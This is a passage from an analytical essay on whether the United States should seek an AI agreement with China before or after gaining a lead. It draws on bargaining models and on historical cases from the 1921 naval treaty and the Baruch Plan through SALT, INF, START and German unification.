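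The trap also applies to some plans more than others. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but not an effort to stay generally ahead in technology. Aschenbrenner's plan is plainly a race to superintelligence. Pursuing Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months might not be, unless China expected that lead to become decisive.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

A government that might lose the race has a reason to want protection for the loser. Suppose the winner would get 0.90 of the gains from AI and the loser 0.10, and that racing would leave each side 0.10 worse off. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, its expected share is 0.66, or 0.56 after subtracting the harm from racing. China's is 0.34, or 0.24 after the same subtraction. Any agreement that gives the United States between 0.56 and 0.76 of the gains, and China the rest, is better for both than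 racing.

Once the United States has won, both sides have already spent resources on the race, and the United States can hold out for about 0.90. An early deal spares both sides that spending and any danger of losing control of AI during the race.

Overconfidence could prevent an early agreement, as it can in Fearon's model, and a clearer lead would again help. But as it became clearer who would win, the likely winner would gain less from an agreement that insured it against losing.

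Because of the commitment problem, a promise to share the gains would also not be enough, since the winner could rewrite the terms. An early agreement would have to restrain the race itself so that neither side gained that power.

Some Americans called for early talks when China appeared to be catching up. In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib noted in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, and concluded that the rational American response was to collaborate. In *America First Meets Safety First*, published a month later, Brundage and Werner urged President Trump to seek an AI deal. They observed that China had spent a decade investing heavily in its own semiconductor supply chain, which suggests that American leverage might not keep growing.

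However, China may not regard early talks as a meeting of equals. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing about how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a Chinese participant replied. China could suspect that even a balanced agreement would help the United States win the wider rivalry.

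### Waiting for leverage, or using it now

The case for waiting starts from doubt that China would keep an agreement it signed today. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is largely unwilling to make and keep strong commitments. If so, an early deal may be worth very little, and more pressure might get a better one.

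But the United States might not recognize when its leverage had peaked, and waiting could make an agreement harder to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips may spread, supply bottlenecks may loosen, and AI may start to improve itself rapidly, all of which would make monitoring harder. The small number of chip suppliers gives the United States much of its leverage and helps inspectors track chips, so it could lose both advantages at once if it waited too long.

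In October 2026, just after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development, Goldstein and Salib proposed that the United States use its leverage without waiting for a decisive lead. They expect China to reject permanent second place, so they want the United States to be prepared to threaten *throttling* (holding back China's AI progress) to get a deal that restrains both countries. They call this trading throttling for pacing.

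Unlike the win-first plan, this approach would have the United States use its advantage while China was still a serious competitor, and would give China something specific in return for slowing down. In the bargaining models, the threat makes refusal worse for China. China also has more reason to accept a mutual deal than one that preserves American dominance.

The threat would work only if the United States were willing to stop throttling once China complied. Amodei's September plan offered no such exchange. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan also asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.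 If Beijing expects the restrictions to continue whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to get them lifted.

The delays at Tencent and Alibaba suggest that throttling can hurt. It is less clear whether Washington would give it up in a deal. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a path somewhere in between. Goldstein and Salib's strategy requires enforcement strict enough to worry Beijing and a president willing to relax it for the right deal.

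Throttling could also provoke preventive action if it worked too well, because China would fall behind quickly, and that kind of power shift can lead a country to strike first. Amodei's plan preserves the American lead, so it would not give China the way to catch up that it would need to avoid being permanently second.

### A draft agreement that gives up the lead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, would accept that China might catch up. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China jointly stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks, but think the agreement is worth it because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable.

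Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no other country did, they think someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China lead a wider coalition and press other countries to join.

The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out new training runs as large as some from 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make models more dangerous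 without more computing power.

The draft tries to prevent the power shift, so China would not have to trust an American promise about what would happen after victory. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the agreement, and each could run its own checks on the other. But the United States would presumably still own far more chips, and could pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed. China would have to decide whether it could detect a breakout early enough to respond.

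Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They believed their rules would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but might work less well as AI improved. Goldstein and Salib's threat could bring China into such an agreement, but Washington would have to want the agreement more than it wanted to stay ahead.

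## Two offers made from the front: naval limits in 1921 and atomic control in 1946

The United States has been in something like the front-runner's position before. In 1921 it was building enough battleships to overtake Britain and leave Japan far behind, and in 1946 it had the world's only atomic bombs. Both times it offered its rivals a deal. Britain and Japan accepted naval limits that lasted until the end of 1936. The Soviet Union refused a plan for international control of atomic energy and tested its own bomb three years later.

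### The battleships the United States gave up

In November 1921, delegates from Britain, Japan, France and Italy came to Washington to discuss naval arms and disputes in East Asia. Earlier conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had produced only resolutions that governments should study arms limitation. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference with a detailed plan, reprinted in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Hughes argued that governments could not regulate a naval race while it continued, and that the only way out was "to end it now".

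The plan centered on *capital ships*, the battleships and battle cruisers that made up the core of a fleet. The United States was building 15 of them, had spent more than $330 million on them, and had done over 80 percent of the work on some. Hughes offered to scrap all 15, along with 227,740 tons of older battleships. Britain would cancel four planned ships. Japan would abandon eight that it had not begun and scrap seven more, most of them under construction. Both would also scrap many older ships. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which would leave Britain with 22, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. None of the three would build new capital ships for ten years.

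The United States was not yet ahead. Britain's remaining ships came to 580,450 tons, compared with 500,650 for the American ones. But the United States had far more tonnage under construction than any rival. Hughes gave up the lead it was about to gain and got equality with Britain and a margin over Japan in return.

The United States might never have finished the ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that many Americans wanted less involvement abroad after the First World War, and some wanted to spend the money at home. Congress might have cut the program anyway, in which case Hughes traded away something of doubtful value. But Britain and Japan could not count on that, and matching the American program would have been expensive.

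### Why Britain and Japan could believe the offer

The final treaty, printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each country had to remove the guns, turrets, ammunition and radio equipment from any ship due for scrapping, along with either its side armor or its engines. Within 18 months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target.

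The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the parties hardly needed them. Its replacement rules allowed about three years to build a capital ship, and something that size would be hard to hide for that long. Each country also had to tell the others when it laid a keel and when it finished a ship.

The offer was convincing because the United States would destroy the hulls that were about to put it ahead, not because of the $330 million it had already spent, which it could not recover by finishing the ships. Destroying them came close to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, because a later president could not use ships that no longer existed. The guarantee was temporary, since the United States kept its shipyards and could build again if the treaty ended.

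Hughes offered to disarm only if the other main naval powers did too. The treaty took effect in August 1923, 18 months after the signing, so the last deadline for scrapping the condemned ships fell in February 1925. The three main naval powers followed the same timetable, so Japan did not have to weaken itself first and then hope that the United States would do its part.

Japan still had to accept a smaller fleet than its main rival's. Article XIX made this easier by freezing fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, although it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several other island groups. The United States had limited how it could use its naval lead as well as the size of that lead. A fleet fighting thousands of miles from its repair yards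 loses some of its strength, so the American advantage would count for less near Japan, where it was most threatening.

According to the National WWII Museum, Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, also recognized that the limits would make the American fleet smaller and less of a threat to Japan's interests in the Pacific. Without a treaty, Japan would have faced the whole American program and the cost of trying to keep up with it.

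The Americans also had the advantage of reading Japan's diplomatic cables during the talks. Japan's delegates asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but codebreakers under Herbert Yardley learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to. Hughes could therefore hold to the ratio in the opening plan without much fear that Japan would walk out. At the treaty's limits, the difference between 60 and 70 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships allowed. Unlike the front-runner in the bargaining models, Hughes did not have to gamble on how much the other side would accept, and he got better terms as a result.

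The bargain covered more than ships. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) describes a strategy of first settling disputes in the Far East to make war in the Pacific seem less likely, so that governments could then agree to limit their arms. Hughes wanted to settle the disputes and limit arms at the same time. The other agreements from the conference included Japan's withdrawal from Shantung, in China. These settlements may have done as much as the scrapping of ships to make the naval limits acceptable.

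### What the treaty left out, and how it ended

The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* credits the conference with stopping the race in capital ships and making the Pacific considerably safer. But the treaty worked best for the weapons that were easiest to count. Hughes had also proposed total limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain wanted to remain free to build cruisers, and the final treaty limited only their size and guns. Britain and the United States argued about cruisers for years after the treaty.

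Hughes did not propose a limit on naval aircraft. The American plan called such a limit impractical because navies could easily adapt certain commercial aircraft. AI presents the same difficulty on a larger scale because its civilian and military uses overlap.

The treaty would last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, ending it on the earliest possible date. By then the Japanese officers who resented the lower ratio had gained influence, and the government wanted equality. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that a rival will not agree to stay in second place permanently. Even so, the treaty maintained an unequal ratio for more than a decade, which is longer than many people expect the critical period in AI to last.

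### The plan to end the atomic monopoly

Even before the atomic bomb was ready, some American officials wanted to delay negotiations with the Soviet Union. In May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson advised President Truman to postpone discussions about Europe, telling him: "We shall probably hold more cards in our hands later than now." Gill's *Cold War Origins* takes the quotation from the historian Gar Alperovitz. Stimson's advice is an early version of the argument for gaining a lead before negotiating.

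The United States found its atomic monopoly hard to use as leverage. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, explains that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for the large army it was sending home. But the bomb was too destructive to be of much use in influencing which side countries joined. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary all became Communist "people's republics" while the American monopoly lasted.

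The United States considered giving up its atomic monopoly. Early in 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee on international control, advised by a group that included David Lilienthal and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The *Acheson–Lilienthal report*, published that March, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, this authority would do the research on atomic energy and be the technology's sole owner.

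International ownership would make cheating easier to detect. If only the international authority could run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would be a clear warning, and inspectors would not have to work out whether each government's plants were secretly making material for bombs. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

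Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, leaving the UN no time for a long debate.

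Baruch also set out the order of the steps. The authority would first need a charter, and one of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The United States would give up its secrets and its control of atomic activities in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working and the punishments were in place. Baruch argued that a country giving up a "winning weapon" needed more than words to reassure it. But the Soviet Union also needed more than words, because it would have to open its territory to the authority while the United States still had its bombs.

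### The Soviet response

Five days later, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb before meaningful negotiations, while the Americans wanted agreement on controls before they reduced their arsenal. The Soviets also complained that the talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to pressure other countries.

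Soviet records suggest that Moscow did shift its position somewhat in the following six months, although Atomic Archive writes that neither side "budged an inch." According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow's position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

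By the end of the year, the Soviets had also accepted that no veto would apply to inspectors' daily work, but they still would not give up the veto over punishments. The reporter Peter Kihss (1946) called this the only major disagreement left, although the two sides also had not settled when the United States would give up its bombs.

On December 30, 1946, the commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss described the vote as a triumph for Baruch. But the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted the plan. The lopsided vote may even have confirmed a Soviet fear. According to a summary from the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky objected that the authority would be a trust under American domination, because the United States could always count on a majority.

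The talks continued without much progress, and in May 1948 the commission admitted in its third report that they had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is the order of concessions. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, describes the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" to give up the bomb eventually. If the process broke down halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and facilities while the United States still had its weapons.

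A simple example shows how much trust this required. Suppose the Soviet Union assigned a value of 10 to working international control, 0 to continued rivalry, and −30 to opening itself up and then finding that the United States had kept its bombs. To accept, it would have needed to be at least 75 percent sure that the United States would finish the process. If the United States had given up much of its arsenal at the start, so that a broken promise had a value of −10 instead of −30, the Soviet Union would have needed to be only 50 percent sure. A different order of concessions could therefore have made agreement more likely without changing anyone's intentions.

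But a better order would not have helped if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the United States offered. He began a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center notes that careful Soviet diplomacy does not prove that Stalin wanted an agreement, since he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. Gromyko was looking back after decades of rivalry, but if he was right, each side's refusal to give up the bomb helped to justify the other's.

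American insincerity is another possible cause. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that influential Americans seriously considered giving up the monopoly, but that some of the support for international control was weak or cynical. They write that the administration had given up whatever hope it had for such control by mid-1946. Wu more mildly criticizes American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

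Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. If so, the Baruch Plan's failure doesn't prove that keeping the lead until the end ruined the offer. Still, a monopoly was not enough to get an agreement, even on a weapon that many people thought could destroy civilization.

The bargaining models suggest one reason the Soviet Union did not accept the plan. Baruch himself said that another country might need only "several years" to make a bomb. If the Soviet leaders shared that estimate, they could expect the worst of their disadvantage to pass, and they had little reason to accept a permanent system designed while they were weakest. They stalled the talks and built their own bomb.

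### Acheson's "situations of strength"

In February 1950, six months after the Soviet test, Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State, explained a different approach. Time called it the old-fashioned doctrine that "strength bows only to strength". Four years of trying to reach agreement had convinced Acheson that negotiation alone could not bring peace. "Agreements with the Soviet Union are sound when they register existing facts," he told reporters, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950). On this view, the United States should change the facts first and let agreement follow.

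Acheson's main example was Berlin. In 1948, despite earlier agreements, the Soviet Union blocked the Western powers' land routes to the city, and it lifted the blockade only after an airlift had shown that the blockade was not working. The State Department memo *Summary of the main points concerning the relationship between US and USSR* (Love, 1950) sets out the reasoning that weak areas tempted the Soviet government to expand, and that no agreement about them would last while the temptation remained. By this reasoning, military aid and the rebuilding of Western Europe would remove the weakness and so "extend the area of possible agreement".

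This is a reasonable account of why some promises fail. If one side can gain by breaking an agreement, reducing that gain is a good way to protect the agreement. Acheson also ruled out a preventive war in March 1950, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. That June, he said that creating "situations of strength" was the only basis for a lasting agreement. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces his statement.

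Acheson never said how much strength would be enough. He thought that if the United States called for talks in 1950, it could get results only by making dangerous concessions, and that serious talks would have to wait until the weak areas were gone. The U.S. State Department's record of one conversation shows that he wanted to maintain the strength even after an agreement.

Acheson also wanted far more from Moscow than the lifting of a blockade. In a speech at Berkeley, he listed seven areas in which the Soviet Union would have to change. Among other things, it was to allow free elections to unify Germany, Austria and Korea, stop using force to keep unpopular governments in power in Eastern Europe, and cooperate on atomic control. Several of these demands would have required the Soviet Union to give up things it already held, whereas in Berlin the West had been defending its existing position.

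### Coral Bell on why the talks kept receding

"Negotiation from strength" became the usual name for this policy. The Australian scholar Coral Bell traced its history in a 1962 book with that title, and dated its influence on Western diplomacy to 1950. Ian Hall explains how the policy differed from *containment*, the American strategy of stopping Soviet expansion, in Ball and Lee's *Power and International Relations* (2014), a collection of essays about Bell. Supporters of containment expected the struggle to end only when the Soviet system changed from within. Supporters of negotiation from strength thought diplomacy could produce a settlement with the existing Soviet government once the West was strong enough.

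Bell thought the phrase was popular partly because it appealed to people who disagreed with each other. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Negotiation from Strength*, it combined an optimistic view of diplomacy as compromise with a pessimistic view of diplomacy as a way of continuing a war. People who wanted talks and people who wanted more weapons could both support it without agreeing on when the weapons would be sufficient. The claim that a lead in AI will bring agreement can similarly unite people who want to beat China with people who want a treaty.

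She concluded that after ten years of trying to build up its strength, the West had a much worse negotiating position in 1960 than in 1950.

One cause was the difficulty of turning wealth into military power. Michael Wesley's essay in Ball and Lee's collection describes Bell's view that an alliance of democracies tends to do only what its least willing members will accept. NATO members spent more on arms after the Korean War began, but they never raised the forces that even their minimum plans required. The Soviet Union was also building up its power, so the level of strength the West needed kept rising.

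The West did have a period of comparative strength but did not use it to negotiate. According to Wesley, Bell thought John Foster Dulles, who succeeded Acheson in 1953, could not negotiate at the best moment because American public opinion was too hostile to the Soviet Union. Dulles was also personally hostile to talks. Western leaders delayed because they thought negotiating was dangerous when the West was weak and found it politically difficult or unnecessary when the West was strong.

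Bell also argued that people and governments will usually risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The West could persuade Moscow that it would fight to defend Berlin, but it was much less believable that rich, comfortable democracies would risk a nuclear war to push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. The West was therefore strong enough to protect what it had, but not to make the Soviet Union give up Eastern Europe. For the same reason, a lead in AI might discourage a Chinese attack without persuading China to give up the most advanced AI.

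Bell had no access to official documents, and nobody can know what Stalin would have agreed to in 1950. Acheson could also reply that Western strength kept Western Europe free of Soviet control, which mattered a great deal even without a settlement. Bell thought strength had its uses, and later praised the way President Reagan dealt with the Soviet Union. She objected to promising negotiations later and then repeatedly finding reasons not to begin them.

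The recent proposals for AI are open to the same criticism. Aschenbrenner would have the United States make an offer once it has clearly won, but officials could always disagree about whether it had. A target in months, like Anthropic's, would not settle when to make the offer either. If an American government reached an 18-month lead, some of its advisers would surely argue that it could get better terms at 24 months.

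### How far AI resembles battleships and bombs

The table compares the two historical offers with the one that Aschenbrenner proposes to make to China.

| | Naval limits, 1921–22 | Atomic control, 1946 | Aschenbrenner's AI offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advantage when the offer is made | More new ships under construction | The only atomic bombs | A clearly decisive lead |
| When the United States gives up its advantage | At the start, on the same timetable as its rivals | At the end, once controls work | It keeps its lead |
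| What rivals can see | Ships and shipyards | Mines and large plants, if inspectors have access | Data centers, but not algorithms or secret models |
| Time a cheater would need | About three years per ship | A year or less after seizing a plant | Possibly months |
| Who develops the technology | Navies order the ships | Governments | Mostly private companies |

Battleships are a poor comparison for AI because Hughes could use tonnage as a fair measure of a navy's strength, and nobody has an equally good measure for AI. Computing power is the nearest equivalent, and negotiators could count chips and exchange lists of data centers much as the naval powers exchanged lists of ships. But a better algorithm can make the same chips far more capable, so a chip count would be a less reliable measure than tonnage was. The naval treaty scheduled a conference to review technical changes about eight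 years after it took effect, while an AI agreement would probably need one every few months.

The atomic case is closer to AI in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that people in the 1940s faced a new technology that promised great benefits and great danger, and whose science was complex and changing quickly. But they also list important differences. Nuclear tests and materials are easier to monitor than AI, and by 1946 the world had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, whereas many risks from AI are harder to picture and depend more on theory.

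A country that leads in AI may also find it harder to stop than one that leads in nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, additional ones add little. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. If they are right, each American government would have a reason to put off the offer a little longer.

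The American lead in AI is also much smaller than the atomic monopoly was. For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it still could not reach an agreement on atomic control. China already has capable AI models, so it is less likely to feel desperate, but it also has less reason to accept an inferior position.

In 1921 and 1946, the American government could give up what it offered on its own authority, because it had ordered the battleships and controlled the atomic program. Today private companies own most of the data centers and models that the United States would have to limit, and their investors and customers expect new products. Before Washington could make China an offer like Hughes's, it would need the legal power and political support to make those companies give up systems they had already paid to build.

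## Agreements at parity and after a rival's collapse, 1972 to 2002

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bomb, but it later signed several nuclear agreements with the United States. The two countries' forces were roughly equal in 1972. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was falling behind, and at the end of 1991 it broke up. This rivalry allows a comparison of outcomes under different balances of power, although the leaders and weapons also changed.

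### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had about 5,100 nuclear weapons it could deliver and the Soviet Union had 300, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. This 17-to-1 advantage did not lead to limits on those weapons. The Soviet government was determined not to be humiliated again and kept building, while the United States stopped expanding its forces. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, judges that the Soviet buildup had turned American superiority into parity by May 1972.

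That month the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in November 1969, produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, a limit later reduced to 100. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that gave the two sides time for further talks. The table shows the Interim Agreement's main limits, as listed in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

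| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The terms of the 1972 SALT agreement appeared to favor the Soviet Union. White House notes, *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), predicted that critics would say the agreement ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority". But the agreement did not limit *MIRVs*, which are sets of warheads that ride on one missile and strike different targets. The United States was about five years ahead in MIRVs, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

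The two governments found it easier to limit missile defenses. Cameron (2025) reports in *Negotiating Primacy* that a Soviet scientific committee had decided by October 1967 that a national missile defense was not feasible. Moscow therefore gave up little and got a limit on the American program. The United States gave up most of Safeguard, a planned defense system that had survived in the Senate by one vote. The biography *America's Cold Warrior* says Safeguard's main purpose was to give American negotiators leverage.

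Parity may have been a condition of these limits. Before the talks began, Time reported that American supporters of arms control thought Moscow wanted parity so that it would not have to negotiate from weakness. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, expected that closing the gap would make limits easier to agree on. Moscow also had less to gain by waiting than in 1946. Not every nuclear agreement required parity. The two countries banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States was far ahead, but that ban did not freeze the number of weapons either side had.

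Even at parity, neither side was willing to give up its best weapons. The freeze on silos made MIRVs more dangerous, because one missile could now destroy several silos and neither side could build more silos. This hurt the Soviet Union more. By 1980, American officials estimated that it had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 percent for the United States, which had half of its warheads at sea, where they were hard to find.

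Much of the American debate in these years was about the threat from large Soviet missiles. American analysts thought as many as 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive a first strike, but Cameron puts the true figure in 1979 at about 300. Although both governments knew how many launchers the other had, they could still misjudge who was ahead. That mistake would be easier to make with AI.

Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the talks, thought an interim agreement would waste American leverage. He expected Congress to cut funding for Safeguard once the public believed the arms race was over, leaving the United States with little to trade for cuts in large Soviet missiles. He wanted to negotiate limits and reductions at the same time. The United States could lose leverage in the same way if it used chip controls to negotiate an AI agreement in stages and relaxed the controls at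 the first stage.

### The INF Treaty and the case for pressure

The strongest modern case for negotiating from strength is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. In 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20 missiles, but Moscow did not accept. According to *Milestones*, a State Department diplomatic history, the United States deployed its missiles in late 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in response, and the two sides returned in early 1985.

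The treaty they signed two years later eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, which was roughly what Reagan had first asked for. By June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Lifflander (2012), with hundreds of inspectors watching.

Soviet records partly support the view that pressure produced this result. Gorbachev had tied an INF agreement to a larger package that included limits on missile defense. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records a Politburo meeting in February 1987 at which he complained that the talks were reaching a dead end and that Moscow was tolerating American "insolence". Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, although he called this "a step backwards". The timing of the return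 to talks also fits this view. The two governments announced new negotiations in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, so his ideas cannot explain that decision.

Other records suggest that Gorbachev wanted more than relief from pressure. The National Security Archive (2007) concludes that he was willing to go much further on arms cuts than the Americans expected or could match. The National Security Archive (2019) attributes most of the boldest proposals of 1987, including more intrusive inspections, to the Soviet side. If the Soviet government had only been yielding to pressure, it would have offered as little as it could.

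Gorbachev told the Politburo in May 1987 that no enemy would attack the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union could retaliate. If Soviet leaders started counting rifles, he said, "then we can forget about building socialism". The following spring, he began cutting Soviet forces without asking for anything in return. The Center for History and New Media interprets the cuts as a sign of both his commitment to reform and the weakness of an economy that could no longer support its armed forces.

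The deployment gave the United States something to trade, and economic weakness gave Moscow a reason to save money. But Yuri Andropov's government responded to the American missiles by walking out of the talks, while Gorbachev's responded to the same missiles by signing a treaty. The deployment was therefore not enough by itself to produce an agreement, and we can't know whether it was necessary.

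Gorbachev's stated reasons count against the argument that a decisive lead in AI would bring concessions. He was willing to give up missiles because he thought the Soviet Union would still be safe from attack. A front-runner with a decisive strategic advantage would take that sense of safety away from its rivals.

### START I and the price of weakness

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) dealt with the long-range weapons that SALT I had only frozen. Both sides said they wanted *strategic stability*, which originally meant that neither should be tempted to strike first. Cameron argues that they used the phrase to describe incompatible plans. The Soviet Union wanted to limit American missile defenses and accurate new weapons, while the United States wanted to cut the large land-based missiles on which the Soviet Union relied.

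The START I treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, mostly followed the American plan. The Soviet Union agreed to cut the number of its largest missiles from 308 to 154. It had also dropped its demand for new limits on missile defense and accepted loose, unverified limits on cruise missiles at sea. Its main success was keeping mobile missiles, which were harder to destroy than missiles in silos. The United States had wanted to ban them.

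The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules favored the United States. The first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles counted as carrying 10 each, although they could carry 20, so up to 3,000 missiles counted as 1,500. The rules also undercounted the missiles Soviet bombers could carry, but Soviet analysts did not expect their country could afford enough missiles to take full advantage. Bombers with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each, however many they carried. American officials thought the rules would let the United States deploy as many as 9,500 warheads and hold the Soviet Union to about 7,000. Admiral William Crowe, the top American military officer, was "not sure" he could explain why the Soviets had accepted the bomber rule.

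Gorbachev knew the deal was lopsided. He complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" next to his own. But he did not think small nuclear advantages mattered, and some Soviet experts thought the large missiles were too vulnerable to be worth keeping. He had also hoped the United States would reciprocate his generous offers, but it mostly did not. By the summer of 1991 his economy was failing, and he hurried to settle the last disputes before a meeting where he hoped to get Western aid.

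START I is good evidence that a growing lead improves the leading side's terms. It is weaker evidence that a lead makes agreement more likely, because Gorbachev did not much value what he gave up. A Chinese government that regarded advanced AI as essential to its future would bargain much harder.

START II, signed in 1993 after the Soviet collapse, went further in the same direction. It would have banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which were the core of Russia's force. It would still have allowed them on submarines, where the United States had more of its own.

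### What Moscow got for Germany

The talks on German unification also tested what a declining power could obtain. Early in 1990 the Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of troops in East Germany and a legal right to keep them there, based on its victory in 1945. It could trade this position for promises about the future.

Gorbachev at first tried to wait. Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, quotes him telling his advisers in January that they "must strive to win as much time as possible". But his position worsened as he waited. Conservative parties won East Germany's election in March and sped up unification. By May, one of his closest advisers thought a united Germany would inevitably join NATO, and in July Gorbachev agreed to it.

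The settlement that September was a binding treaty. Until Soviet troops left in 1994, neither foreign NATO troops nor German units assigned to NATO could move into the former East Germany. After that, only German troops could normally be stationed there. In separate agreements, Germany committed to large payments, partly to cover the cost of the Soviet withdrawal. Robert Gates, then the US deputy national security adviser, later wrote that "we were trying to bribe the Soviets out of Germany". According to Kramer, Germany met all its financial obligations.

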